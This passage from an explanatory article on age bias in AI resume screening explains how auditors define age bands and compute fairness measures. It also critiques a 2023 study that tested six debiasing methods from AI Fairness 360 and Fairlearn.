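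Audit requirements could have a more direct effect because they determine what vendors measure. New York City's audit law requires results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age. An Illinois law on video interviews makes employers who rely solely on AI report applicants' race and ethnicity. Neither law explains how the imbalance began. The New York law took effect in July 2023, three years after *No computation without representation* documented the focus on race and gender. Such rules may still prolong the imbalance, since a vendor that has passed the required audit has little reason to pay for another that covers age.

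### Who builds the systems, and what makes the news

Chu, Nyrup and colleagues write that younger people dominate the design of technology, so older people's needs go unnoticed, but they give no figures for the ages of AI developers. Even if the claim is true, it would not explain why fairness researchers test age less than gender or race, because women and several ethnic minorities are also underrepresented in computing, and researchers study their treatment most.

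Ethics guidelines suggest that age gets little attention in the public debate about AI. A search of 146 English-language guidelines on AI ethics for terms such as "ageism", "older" and "elderly" found that 34 mentioned age bias and only 12 did more than include it in a list. The search did not count mentions of race and gender, so it cannot show whether age gets less attention than they do. In *AI ageism*, the sociologist Justyna Stypinska calls research on the subject unsystematic and incomplete.

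News coverage may do more than the age of developers to explain why researchers test age less. Lenders and Oloo observe that papers on criminal justice became more common after ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS in 2016, and papers on employment became more common after the 2018 news about Amazon's recruiting tool. The timing alone doesn't show that the news caused these increases. But ProPublica also published the COMPAS data, and 69 of the 280 experiments that Simson and colleagues surveyed used it. ProPublica's report on age limits in Facebook job advertisements led to lawsuits and a settlement, but not to a standard dataset for testing age bias.

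### Where researchers do test age

Age is a routine subject in software engineering research on fairness. *Software Fairness* (2022), a survey of that research, reports that age, race and gender together account for about 72.5% of the works it covers. It attributes this to the usual tabular datasets, which include these traits as columns that researchers can easily change. The figure does not show how many works tested age.

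One of these datasets is German Credit, a set of loan applicants that appears in 26 of the 280 experiments in Simson and colleagues' survey. Age is one of its more dependable columns. By contrast, ten of 22 publications reported extracting applicants' sex from the dataset, although the column they used does not contain it. Researchers usually divide the applicants at age 25, and the disadvantaged group is often the young. Adding another trait can make that group tiny. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports only two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under. A debiasing method that succeeds on German Credit may have reduced bias against young borrowers, but that is little evidence that it would help a 60-year-old job applicant.

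Tests of stereotypes also cover age. *BBQ* (2021) introduced 58,492 multiple-choice items for language models. In one age item, reproduced in *Ask LLMs Directly, "What shapes your bias?"* (2024), a grandson and his grandmother are trying to book an Uber, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The short version doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. A model that keeps choosing the grandmother is relying on a stereotype. A longer version includes the answer, to test whether a model will follow the stereotype even when the stated facts contradict it.

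*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, includes BBQ, so many developers have had access to an age test for years. But age makes up only a small part of BBQ. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) lists 3,680 items on age, compared with 5,672 on gender identity and 6,880 on race or ethnicity. Another 27,120 combine race with gender or social class, while no category combines age with another trait. An item about a grandmother and a phone also doesn't measure how a model would judge an older applicant's resume.

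The high count in software engineering and the low one from Lenders and Oloo are compatible, because a paper can include age as a data column without studying ageing. Age is far better covered than religion or disability, and researchers regularly use it when they need a protected trait for a benchmark. But they do neglect older applicants in particular, and the neglect is most serious in hiring, where the resume datasets lack ages and the largest audits of language models hold age constant. When a vendor says it has tested its system for age bias, the buyer should ask which ages it compared and whether the test used job applications.

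## Choosing age groups and measuring the gap

An auditor can pass or fail the same screening system depending on where they divide applicants into age groups. To measure the gap, the auditor finds out applicants' ages, sorts them into groups, compares the groups' selection rates, checks whether chance could explain the difference, and compares applicants with similar qualifications. A mistake at any step can hide a real gap or produce a false one.

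### Finding out applicants' ages

The best source of age data is a date of birth that the employer already holds. An employer without one can ask applicants on a separate, voluntary form that neither the recruiters nor the hiring system can read, although people who fear ageism may decline to answer. If neither source is available, an auditor can estimate ages from graduation years.

Estimated ages usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a system selects 27% of applicants in their 40s and 14% of those in their 50s, and the two groups are the same size. If the estimates wrongly place a random fifth of each group in the other, the measured rates become 24.4% and 16.6%. The measured gap is then 7.8 percentage points instead of the true 13.

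The auditor also has to decide who counts as an applicant. The total should include people who gave up halfway through an online test. Otherwise, the test can cause older applicants to drop out without lowering their group's measured selection rate.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that the system passes an applicant to the next stage, and let *A* be the applicant's age group. The two simplest measures compare the groups' selection rates by subtraction and by division:

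Statistical parity difference = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = older) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = younger)

Adverse impact ratio = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = older) ÷ P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = younger)

The second formula assumes that the older group is the disadvantaged one. Here is an invented employer with 100 applicants in each age band:

| Age band | Selected out of 100 | Difference from the 30s | Ratio to the 30s |
|---|---|---|---|
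| 20s | 20 | −10 points | 0.67 |
| 30s | 30 | – | – |
| 40s | 27 | −3 points | 0.90 |
| 50s | 14 | −16 points | 0.47 |

Many American auditors would start by dividing these applicants at 40, when federal protection begins. The system selects 41 of the 200 older applicants (20.5%) and 50 of the 200 younger ones (25%). The statistical parity difference is −4.5 points and the adverse impact ratio is 20.5 ÷ 25 = 0.82. This ratio passes the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning, even though applicants in their 50s are less than half as likely to be selected as those in their 30s.

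Pooling hides this because applicants in their 40s do nearly as well as those in their 30s and raise the older group's average, while applicants in their 20s do badly and lower the younger group's. The pooled ratio also depends on how many people of each age apply. If 300 people in their 20s had applied instead of 100, the rate for the under-40s would be 22.5% and the ratio would rise to 0.91, with no change in how the system treats anyone.

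The four-fifths rule, as Mujtaba and Mahapatra describe it, compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. Here the 30s have the highest rate, and the ratios for the 20s and the 50s are both below 0.8. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group", so applying it to age goes beyond what it was written for. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, and the National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026. The ratio will still be a useful description of a gap even if the rule loses its official status.

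An auditor should report the selection rates themselves along with their difference and ratio, because either measure alone can make a large disparity look small. If a system selects 2% of older applicants and 4% of younger ones, the difference is only two points, but the ratio is 0.5. If it selects 80% and 98%, the ratio is a passable 0.82, but the system rejects older applicants at ten times the rate of younger ones. None of these figures account for applicants' qualifications, so they can't show whether the gap was justified.

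### Could the gap be chance?

A standard check divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined. If the system treated the groups alike, *z* would fall beyond ±1.96 by chance about 5% of the time. By convention, auditors call a result beyond ±1.96 statistically significant.

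Comparing people over 40 with those under 40 gives *z* = −1.07. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time. Comparing people in their 50s with those in their 30s gives *z* = −2.73, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only 0.6% of the time.

Four bands give six possible pairs, though, and an auditor who tests all six is more likely to find a false gap. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by six, to 0.83%, and the gap between the 50s and the 30s is still statistically significant at that level. A single chi-squared test of whether all four bands have the same underlying rate gives a p-value of 3.2%. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistics program R, avoids the problem by comparing only two groups, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate fairness across more than two.

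Statistical significance depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. With 1,000 applicants per band and the same rates, the gap between over- and under-40s would be highly significant (*z* = −3.39), but the ratio would still be 0.82. With the original 100 per band, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.57 to 1.18, so the system's "pass" is weak evidence that it treats the groups alike.

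### At what age recruiters start to penalise applicants

These bands end at round numbers for convenience, but real data can show where the penalty begins. In *Prime Years, Hidden Bias*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 14 million applications to 451,692 jobs posted on the Chinese platform Liepin between 2018 and 2021. Human recruiters, not a screening system, made the decisions. They first saw a summary card with the applicant's name, gender, age, location, education, years of experience, job title and current employer, and they clicked through to the full resume for about 37% of applications. The researchers counted an application as a callback if the recruiter marked it as suitable or saved it.

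Most research on age compares people decades apart. Yu and colleagues compared applicants one year apart, in 30 comparisons that began with 26-year-olds against 25-year-olds and ended with 55-year-olds against 54-year-olds. They compared applicants to the same job and adjusted for the other information on the card, including years of experience. Between ages 31 and 50, each extra year lowered the chance of a full review by an average of 0.51 percentage points, a relative drop of 1.47%.

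The drops were much larger at ages 40 and 50. Applicants aged 40 were 3.22% less likely to get a full review than those aged 39, and applicants aged 50 were 4.70% less likely than those aged 49. Recruiters seem to have used round numbers as rough cut-offs when deciding whose resume to open. Among applicants whose resumes they opened, the chance of a callback also fell with age, by 1.66% a year, but without the extra drops at 40 and 50.

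The data are observational, so some other difference between applicants could explain the pattern. The researchers therefore compared applicants to the same job whose cards were identical except for age, and the penalty was similar. They also followed individual applicants and found that recruiters opened their resumes less often once the card showed them as a year older. Recruiters could see the name of an applicant's current employer and the researchers could not, but adjusting for wages and work history changed little. The main limit is that the data cover mostly well-educated people aged 25 to 55 applying for white-collar jobs in Chinese cities.

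### Where to put the cut-offs

On Liepin, splitting applicants at 40 would have put many people who already faced a penalty into the younger comparison group. Before adjusting for experience, the chance of a full review rose slightly between ages 26 and 30 and then fell, and by 38 it was lower than at 25. An auditor who suspects a similar pattern should compare older bands with applicants around 30, not with everyone under 40.

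Comparing neighbouring age bands can miss the gradual decline that a comparison of distant bands would show. A yearly fall of 1.47% gives a ratio of about 0.985 between neighbouring ages, which nobody would investigate. Over the twenty years from 30 to 50, the ratio falls to 0.985²⁰, or about 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule.

A similar problem can arise when the stages of hiring are audited separately. Compared with a 25-year-old, a 40-year-old on Liepin was 6.59% less likely to get a full review and, once reviewed, 17.44% less likely to get a callback. The ratios for the two stages are about 0.93 and 0.83, both above the four-fifths threshold, but their product is 0.77, which is below it. An employer could therefore pass separate audits of its resume filter and interview selection even though the combined process fails.

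Age groups should start and end where a cut-off might be. A group from 35 to 44 can hide a drop at 40 because it averages people on both sides of it. Age 35 is worth checking as well as 40 and 50, because Yu and colleagues note that it is the most common upper limit in job advertisements where the law allows such limits. A model trained on recruiters' clicks could learn the same cut-offs, and an employer could add new ones with a filter.

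No single set of age bands suits every job. The age penalty on Liepin began at about 29 to 31 for women and 31 to 33 for men. It began in the late 20s in jobs that asked for three years' experience or less, and after 35 in jobs that asked for more than five. An auditor should choose the bands before seeing the results, based on what is known about the job, because trying several divisions and reporting only the most favorable one can make many systems look fair.

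Comparing narrow age bands takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one at 40 on Liepin (1.19 percentage points, from 37%), an auditor would need about 26,000 applicants of each age. For ten-year bands that differ by five points, the auditor would need about 1,400 applicants in each band. Few employers could find a drop at a single age in their own records, but they can look for one by giving the system the same test resume with different graduation years.

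### Comparing applicants with similar qualifications

An employer may answer that the applicants in their 50s in the example were less qualified. One way to check is to compare selection rates among applicants who meet the same requirements, such as a nursing licence or a given test score. Yu and colleagues sensibly adjusted for what the recruiter could see when making the decision.

An auditor shouldn't adjust for a requirement that may itself be discriminatory. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with more than five years' experience. Older and younger applicants with the same experience then fare equally well, so adjusting for experience hides the rule's harm to older applicants.

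Equalized odds is a stricter test that uses a record of who was really qualified. Let *Y* = 1 for qualified applicants and *Y* = 0 for unqualified ones. The system satisfies equalized odds if, for both values of *y*,

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = older) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = younger)

In words, qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whatever their age, and so do unqualified ones. The example employer could pass this test exactly:

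| | Recorded as qualified | Selected | Recorded as unqualified | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30s | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| 50s | 10 | 5 (50%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |

The totals are still 30 and 14, so the adverse impact ratio is still 0.47, but by this measure the system is fair.

Equalized odds relies on an accurate record of who was qualified. Suppose recruiters had wrongly marked 40 of the older applicants as unqualified, and the system selected 10% of them, as it did the rest of the "unqualified" group. Then 50 people in their 50s were really qualified, and the system selected nine of them (18%), compared with 50% of the qualified people in their 30s. Equalized odds calculated from the recruiters' biased labels would not have shown this gap. Employers also rarely find out whether the people they rejected could have done the job, so the record is incomplete even when recruiters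 label applicants fairly.

*Fairmetrics* also lists sufficiency, which requires that, once the system's decision is known, age adds no information about who is qualified. The example fails this criterion because 25 of the 30 selected applicants in their 30s were qualified according to the record (83%), compared with only 5 of the 14 in their 50s (36%). When the recorded share of qualified people differs between groups, an imperfect system generally can't satisfy both criteria, so a vendor that reports only one may have chosen the one that makes its system look better.

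### Measures that need no age groups

Some researchers avoid age bands and measure how strongly the system's decisions depend on age as a number. Ordinary correlation is a poor choice for this because it detects only a steady rise or fall. If we assign everyone in the example the middle age of their band (25, 35, 45 or 55), the correlation between age and selection is only −0.06, because the selection rate rises with age before it falls.

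Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed using maximal correlation, also known as the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient:

HGR(*A*, *Ŷ*) = sup ρ(*f*(*A*), *g*(*Ŷ*)), taken over all functions *f* and *g*

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation. The measure is the highest correlation obtainable by converting age and the decision into new numbers. Zero means that age and the decision are independent, and one means that they are completely dependent. When the decision is yes or no, the best *f* replaces each age with the selection rate at that age. In the example this gives 0.15, more than twice the ordinary correlation.

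*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) identifies three weaknesses of maximal correlation. First, if every applicant has a different age, measured to the day, *f* can match each age to that applicant's own result, and the measure reaches one even if age has no influence. Practical versions prevent this by limiting *f* and *g*, but the result then depends on technical settings that are hard to interpret. Second, the measure is above zero when older applicants' scores are more spread out than younger applicants' but have the same average. Third, it does not depend on the size of the differences in score, so halving them all leaves the value unchanged.

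Their alternative measures how much the average score changes with age, using a curve whose shape the auditor chooses. For a straight line, the measure is |cov(*A*, *S*) ÷ var(*A*)|, where *S* is the score or decision. This is the size of the line's slope, which is 0.21 percentage points per year in the example. The slope is easy to explain, but a straight line fits this example badly. It predicts a gap of about six points between the 20s and the 50s, whereas the largest real gap is 16 points, between the 30s and the 50s. Adding a squared term lets the curve bend.

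Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, offer a measure that stays close to selection rates. If *m*(*a*) is the selection rate at age *a* and *m̄* is the overall rate, then

GDP = E[ |*m*(*A*) − *m̄*| ]

where E is the average over all applicants. It is the typical distance between the selection rate at an applicant's own age and the overall rate. In the example the overall rate is 22.75%, the four bands differ from it by 2.75, 7.25, 4.25 and 8.75 points, and the average is 5.75 points. With only two groups, the measure equals the size of the statistical parity difference multiplied by twice the product of the groups' shares of applicants. Dividing the example at 40 therefore gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 points, less than half the value from four bands.

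GDP can be small even when the system rejects everyone in an age group, if that group makes up a small share of applicants. If 1% of applicants are over 60 and the system rejects all of them but selects 25% of everyone else, the same formula gives a GDP of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about half a percentage point. GDP also has no sign, so it can't show whether older or younger applicants lose out.

To calculate it, an auditor has to estimate *m*(*a*) from limited data. Jiang and colleagues compare dividing ages into bins with a smoothing method that also counts applicants of nearby ages but gives them less weight. As the number of applicants *N* grows, the squared error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−2/3) with bins and *N*^(−4/5) with smoothing, so smoothing is more accurate with large samples. But their proof assumes that the selection rate changes gradually with age. The drops at 40 and 50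 on Liepin suggest that it may not, and smoothing would blur those drops. The safest approach is to plot the selection rate against age, look for steps, and use a single number only as a supplement.

### Separating age from experience

Changing the age on a resume also means changing the applicant's history. Ignoring overlaps such as part-time study, a person's age is a sum:

age = age on leaving education + years worked + years not worked

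If two people left education at 22 and are now 30 and 55, the older one has spent 25 more years working, doing other things, or both.

Researchers fill the extra years in one of two ways, and each introduces its own bias:

| Design | What the older applicant's resume shows | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal experience | The same relevant experience, plus a gap or years in another field | Overstates the age penalty, because the reader may be reacting to the gap |
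| Experience that matches age | A longer career in the same field | Understates the penalty where extra experience is an advantage, and overstates it where the applicant looks overqualified |

Whether an experiment finds age discrimination can depend on how it fills the older applicants' extra years. The online appendix to Neumark, Burn and Button's *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2017) describes an experiment by Baert and colleagues with applicants aged 38, 44 and 50. All applicants had the same number of years in the field just after leaving school and again just before applying. In between, the older applicants had extra years of inactivity, work in another field or work in the same field, depending on the version of the test. They received fewer callbacks if they had been inactive or worked in another field, but not if they had worked in the same field. Neumark and colleagues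 warn against reading too much into this, because the age range was narrow and there were only 192 tests of each version.

The appendix also shows why published figures need careful interpretation. Many older studies sent a pair of applications to each employer and reported "net discrimination", which leaves out employers who rejected both applicants. In a 1997 study of applicants aged 32 and 57, 79 of 775 employers responded positively to at least one of the pair. Of these, 34 responded positively only to the younger applicant, 13 only to the older one and 32 to both. Net discrimination was about 26.5%. The same responses give callback rates of 8.5% for the younger applicant and 5.8% for the older one, a difference of 2.7 points and a ratio of 0.68.

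With records of real applicants, an auditor can't assign experience and has to adjust for it statistically. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, provide a way to state what the adjustment should achieve. They separate the direct effect of a trait from its effect through a factor that the decision-maker may legitimately use. Their example is a risk score for offenders, with prior offences as the legitimate factor, but the same reasoning works for hiring. If the score is *s* = *f*(*a*, *x*), where *a* is age and *x* is years of experience, then

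d*s*/d*a* = ∂*f*/∂*a* + (∂*f*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*a*)

The first term is the direct effect of age and should be zero. The second is the effect through experience, which is acceptable if the job needs experience. They also require the score to give experience the same weight that it has in the real outcome.

That condition detects the problem in the earlier example of the deleted age field, where the model deducted points for work history that the recruiters had valued. Age isn't an input, so the model has no direct age effect, but it gives experience the wrong weight. The method still relies on someone deciding that experience is legitimate, and on an outcome that reflects its value correctly. It also needs enough applicants whose experience isn't typical for their age, such as people who changed careers or returned to work after a long break.

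An auditor testing software can have it score any number of versions of the same resume, which researchers who write to employers cannot do. The auditor can give the older applicant a longer career in the same field, years in another field, or a gap, and compare each version with the younger applicant's resume. If the older applicant scores lower in all three versions, age or the graduation year is probably responsible. If only the version with the gap scores lower, the system is penalising gaps, which needs a different fix and also affects younger people who took time out to care for a child. First names should suit the year of birth, as they did in the experiment by Neumark and colleagues, who drew them from the most common names for each age group.

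## Debiasing a resume-screening model

If an audit traces an age gap to the model, the developer can try debiasing it by changing the training data, the learning procedure or the outputs to reduce differences between groups. Harris (2023) ran the main test of debiasing for age in *Mitigating Age Biases in Resume Screening AI Models*. He trained a model on the decisions of people who preferred younger candidates, then applied six debiasing methods from two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. All six narrowed the age gap. But some of the published figures contradict each other, and the paper doesn't show whether the debiased models could still distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

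Harris had done two earlier studies of this kind. For *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms for Decision Making* (2020), he collected ratings of 150 applicants for three jobs and trained an algorithm on them. The algorithm picked up the raters' biases. Combining three debiasing methods gave the best results but made the system more complex. For *Age Bias* (2022), he asked people to rate resumes for an IT job and found more bias by age than by race or gender.

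### The raters and their decisions

For the 2023 experiment, Harris chose an advertisement for a mid-level IT job in the London area and 12 real CVs from a CV website. Three executive recruiters judged all 12 good enough for a first interview. He then made 12 versions of each CV, one for every combination of three races (White, Black and Asian), two genders and two ages (about 35 and about 55), which gave 144 documents. Names, club memberships and charity work hinted at race or gender. More than 20 years of work, or a degree more than 20 years old, indicated an older candidate.

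Harris hired 144 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each rater saw all 12 CVs, each with a different combination of traits, and decided whether to invite the candidate for an interview, which produced 1,728 decisions. Before starting, raters practised on other CVs until they matched the majority verdict of three personnel experts four times out of five. He also showed them the text of the UK law that forbids discrimination in hiring by age, gender or race.

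The raters still invited 75.3% of the younger candidates and 53.1% of the older ones. They invited 68.8% of men and 59.7% of women, and 66.1% of White, 64.6% of Black and 62.0% of Asian candidates. Every CV appeared at both ages, so weaker CVs among the older candidates can't explain the age gap.

Harris calls the bias implicit, or unconscious, but the experiment doesn't establish that. He didn't measure the raters' attitudes, and 69% of them said afterwards that they had noticed the candidates' ages. The experiment also doesn't fully separate age from experience, since some raters may have rejected the older candidates as overqualified.

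The paper's significance test is also odd. Harris used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. Its degrees of freedom are the number of groups minus one, and the number of observations minus the number of groups. Two age groups and 144 observations should give 1 and 142, but Harris reports 9 and 134. Those values would fit ten groups, and no part of the design has ten groups.

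The age gap is nevertheless far too large to be due to chance. With 864 decisions for each age, the *z* test from the previous section gives 9.6, although it ignores that each rater made 12 of the decisions. The same test gives 3.9 for gender, so the raters' preference for men was probably real too, though the paper reports a significant difference only for age.

### What the model learned from them

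Harris trained a neural network with four hidden layers and an output layer on these decisions. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights in those calculations. Harris's network selected 75.8% of younger candidates and 52.5% of older ones, so the adverse impact ratio was 0.69, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

| Gap in selection rates | Raters | Model |
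|---|---|---|
| Younger minus older | 22.2 points | 23.3 points |
| Men minus women | 9.1 points | 4.1 points |
| White minus Asian | 4.1 points | 1.2 points |

Harris found no statistically significant change in any of the biases between the raters and the model. The model therefore copied the raters' age bias at about the same strength, but the experiment can't show that the model made age bias worse or weakened the other two biases.

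It is also unclear what the model was tested on. Harris mentions 32 unseen resumes but also reports using a third of the 1,728 decisions as the test set. The second is more plausible, because with 32 resumes, 16 of each age, selection rates would be multiples of 6.25%, and 75.8% is not. But about 12 raters judged each resume, so unless Harris put all the ratings of a resume in the same set, the training data included most of the test resumes. The result would then show that the model could reproduce opinions about resumes it was trained on, which is easier than assessing new ones.

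### Methods that change the inputs

Two of the six methods edit the resume data before the model sees it. AI Fairness 360 offers the disparate impact remover, which, according to the documentation of AIF360 (the toolkit's short name), edits the values of inputs while keeping the order of people within each group. For an input *x*, such as years of experience, and an applicant in age group *a*, one version of the repair is

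*x*′ = (1 − *λ*)*x* + *λM*⁻¹(*Fₐ*(*x*))

*Fₐ*(*x*) is the applicant's rank within their own age group, as a fraction from 0 to 1. *M*⁻¹ turns that rank into a value on a common scale that lies halfway between the two groups' distributions. The developer sets the repair level *λ* from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair).

Suppose years of experience are normally distributed in two age groups, with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3 among candidates aged 35, and a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6 among those aged 55. The common scale has a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of 4.5. A younger candidate with 15 years and an older one with 36 are each one standard deviation above their group's mean, so full repair gives both 25.5. The repaired figure no longer indicates a candidate's age group.

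Fairlearn's correlation remover makes a simpler change. It looks for new values *z* that stay as close as possible to the old ones but have no linear correlation with age:

minimise Σ(*zᵢ* − *xᵢ*)² subject to Σ*zᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *ā*) = 0

The solution is *z* = *x* − *β*(*a* − *ā*), where *ā* is the average age and *β* is the extra years of experience that go with each extra year of age. In the example *β* is 0.9 and, if the groups are equally large, *ā* is 45. The younger candidate's 15 years become 24 and the older candidate's 36 become 27. Both groups now average 21, but the older candidates' values are still more spread out. A value very far from 21 therefore probably belongs to an older candidate, and a neural network can use that.

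The correlation remover can treat age as a number, while the disparate impact remover needs it divided into groups. Both need to know each new applicant's age to edit their data. The disparate impact remover also repairs each input separately, so inputs that reveal nothing about age on their own may still reveal it in combination. Both methods work only on numbers that a program has extracted from a resume, not on its raw text.

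### Methods that change the training

Both toolkits include a version of adversarial debiasing. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes the algorithm. The developer trains a predictor to make the hiring decision and, alongside it, an adversary to infer the applicant's age from the predictor's output alone. Training rewards the predictor for good decisions and penalises it when the adversary infers age accurately. If a capable adversary can't do better than chance, the output contains no information about age, so selection rates are equal across age groups.

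Let *L*ₚ be the predictor's error and *L*ₐ the adversary's. A gradient is a list showing how fast an error rises as each weight increases, and ordinary training moves the weights against it. Zhang and colleagues replace the predictor's gradient with

∇*L*ₚ − proj(∇*L*ₚ) − *α*∇*L*ₐ

where proj(∇*L*ₚ) is the part of ∇*L*ₚ that lies along ∇*L*ₐ, and all gradients are with respect to the predictor's weights. Suppose there are two weights, ∇*L*ₚ is (3, 4) and ∇*L*ₐ is (1, 0). Ordinary training would lower both weights, but lowering the first one also helps the adversary. The projection is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which improves the decisions without helping the adversary. With *α* = 1, the last term changes this to (−1, 4). Training then raises the first weight and makes the adversary's job harder. A larger *α* puts more emphasis on fairness.

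Zhang and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation. One input is the protected trait *r*, which is 0 or 1, and another is a measurement *u* that tends to be higher when *r* is 1. An ordinary model gives each a weight of 0.7. The debiased model gives *u* a weight of 0.6 and *r* a weight of −0.6. The negative weight cancels out the information about *r* contained in *u*, which a model without access to *r* could not do. This is another reason deleting the age field can make a system harder to repair.

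The method is hard to run. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* demonstrates it on census data, with sex as the protected trait. The first attempt gave selection rates of 98% for women and 48% for men. After changes to the network and its training settings, the rates were 74% and 87%, with an overall accuracy of 80%. Fairlearn also warns of mode collapse, in which the model gives everyone the same answer. A collapsed model has no age gap, so Fairlearn advises developers to track both accuracy and selection rates during training.

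Exponentiated gradient, the other Fairlearn method that changes the training, sets an explicit limit on unfairness. The goal is to minimise the error err(*h*) of a model *h* while keeping each age group's selection rate within *ε* of the overall rate. The algorithm turns each limit into a penalty:

*L*(*h*, *λ*) = err(*h*) + Σ*λₖ*(*gₖ*(*h*) − *ε*)

Here *gₖ*(*h*) measures how far a group's selection rate is above or below the overall rate, with a separate term for each direction, and *λₖ* is the penalty for exceeding the limit. The algorithm starts with low penalties and trains a model. If the model selects too few older candidates, the penalty on that shortfall rises in proportion to exp(*η* × the sum of past excesses), where *η* controls how fast it rises. The next model trains on the same data with new error weights, so that rejecting an older candidate counts as a bigger mistake. After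 many rounds, the algorithm combines the models by picking one at random for each applicant, according to fixed probabilities.

This method has a practical advantage over editing the inputs, because the finished system doesn't need to know an applicant's age. Its drawbacks are that it requires training many models and that the same applicant may get a different answer on a second try.

### A method that changes the outputs

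Equalized-odds post-processing changes some of a model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) uses two probabilities for each of two age groups: the chance that an applicant the model selected stays selected, and the chance that an applicant it rejected is selected instead.

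Let *T* be the share of qualified applicants in a group whom the model selects and *F* the share of unqualified ones. If *p* and *q* are the two probabilities for that group, the new shares are

*T*′ = *pT* + *q*(1 − *T*) and *F*′ = *pF* + *q*(1 − *F*)

The program finds the probabilities that make *T*′ equal for both groups and *F*′ equal for both groups, while keeping *T*′ − *F*′ as large as possible. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The code then changes randomly chosen decisions to match these probabilities.

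Suppose the model selects 80% of qualified younger applicants but only 60% of qualified older ones, and 20% of unqualified applicants of either age. No random change can make the decisions about older applicants more accurate, so the solution makes those about younger applicants less accurate. It rejects about 27% of the younger applicants whom the model had selected and accepts about 7% of those it had rejected. The model then selects 60% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both age groups, but no older applicant benefits.

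Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage of a kind, because the employer is now worse off when the model is inaccurate for the disadvantaged group and so has a reason to improve it. But the method suits Harris's experiment badly, because the training data recorded who was qualified only through the raters' biased decisions. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and still leave older candidates 22 points behind.

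### What happened to the age gap

Harris first tried each method alone, then combined the three from each toolkit. The table gives his selection rates, the gap and adverse impact ratio recalculated from those rates, and his published values for both measures.

| Treatment | Younger selected | Older selected | Gap from the rates | Published gap | Ratio from the rates | Published ratio | Theil index |
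|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 52.5% | 0.233 | 0.308 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| Disparate impact remover | 69.2% | 59.1% | 0.101 | 0.146 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 70.1% | 58.2% | 0.119 | 0.170 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Equalized odds | 68.3% | 60.0% | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| All three, AI Fairness 360 | 65.4% | 62.9% | 0.025 | 0.069 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.16 |
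| Correlation remover | 70.2% | 58.1% | 0.121 | 0.171 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 71.7% | 56.6% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial classifier | 69.6% | 58.7% | 0.109 | 0.163 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| All three, Fairlearn | 67.1% | 61.2% | 0.059 | 0.101 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.21 |

Every treatment except exponentiated gradient alone raised the ratio above 0.8. Equalized odds was the best single method, and each combination did better than any of its parts. The AI Fairness 360 combination left a gap of 2.5 points, and the Fairlearn combination left a gap of 5.9 points.

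Harris divided the younger group's rate by the older group's, which inverts the usual ratio, so the published 1.44 for the untreated model is equivalent to 0.69. A reader who applied the four-fifths rule to 1.44 would wrongly conclude that the model had passed. The 1.38 for equalized odds is an error even by his method, because 68.3 ÷ 60.0 is 1.138. A digit was probably dropped.

The published gaps do not match the selection rates. The paper defines statistical parity difference in the usual way, as the difference between the two groups' selection rates. For the untreated model that is 0.758 − 0.525 = 0.233, but the paper reports 0.308. The published figures may be relative gaps instead. Dividing each difference by the younger group's rate gives 0.307 for the untreated model and 0.146, 0.170 and 0.122 for the three single methods from AI Fairness 360, almost exactly what Harris published.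 The results are also close for Fairlearn's single methods, but not for the combinations, where this calculation gives 0.038 and 0.088 instead of 0.069 and 0.101. The selection rates are safer to use because they at least fit the raters' results.

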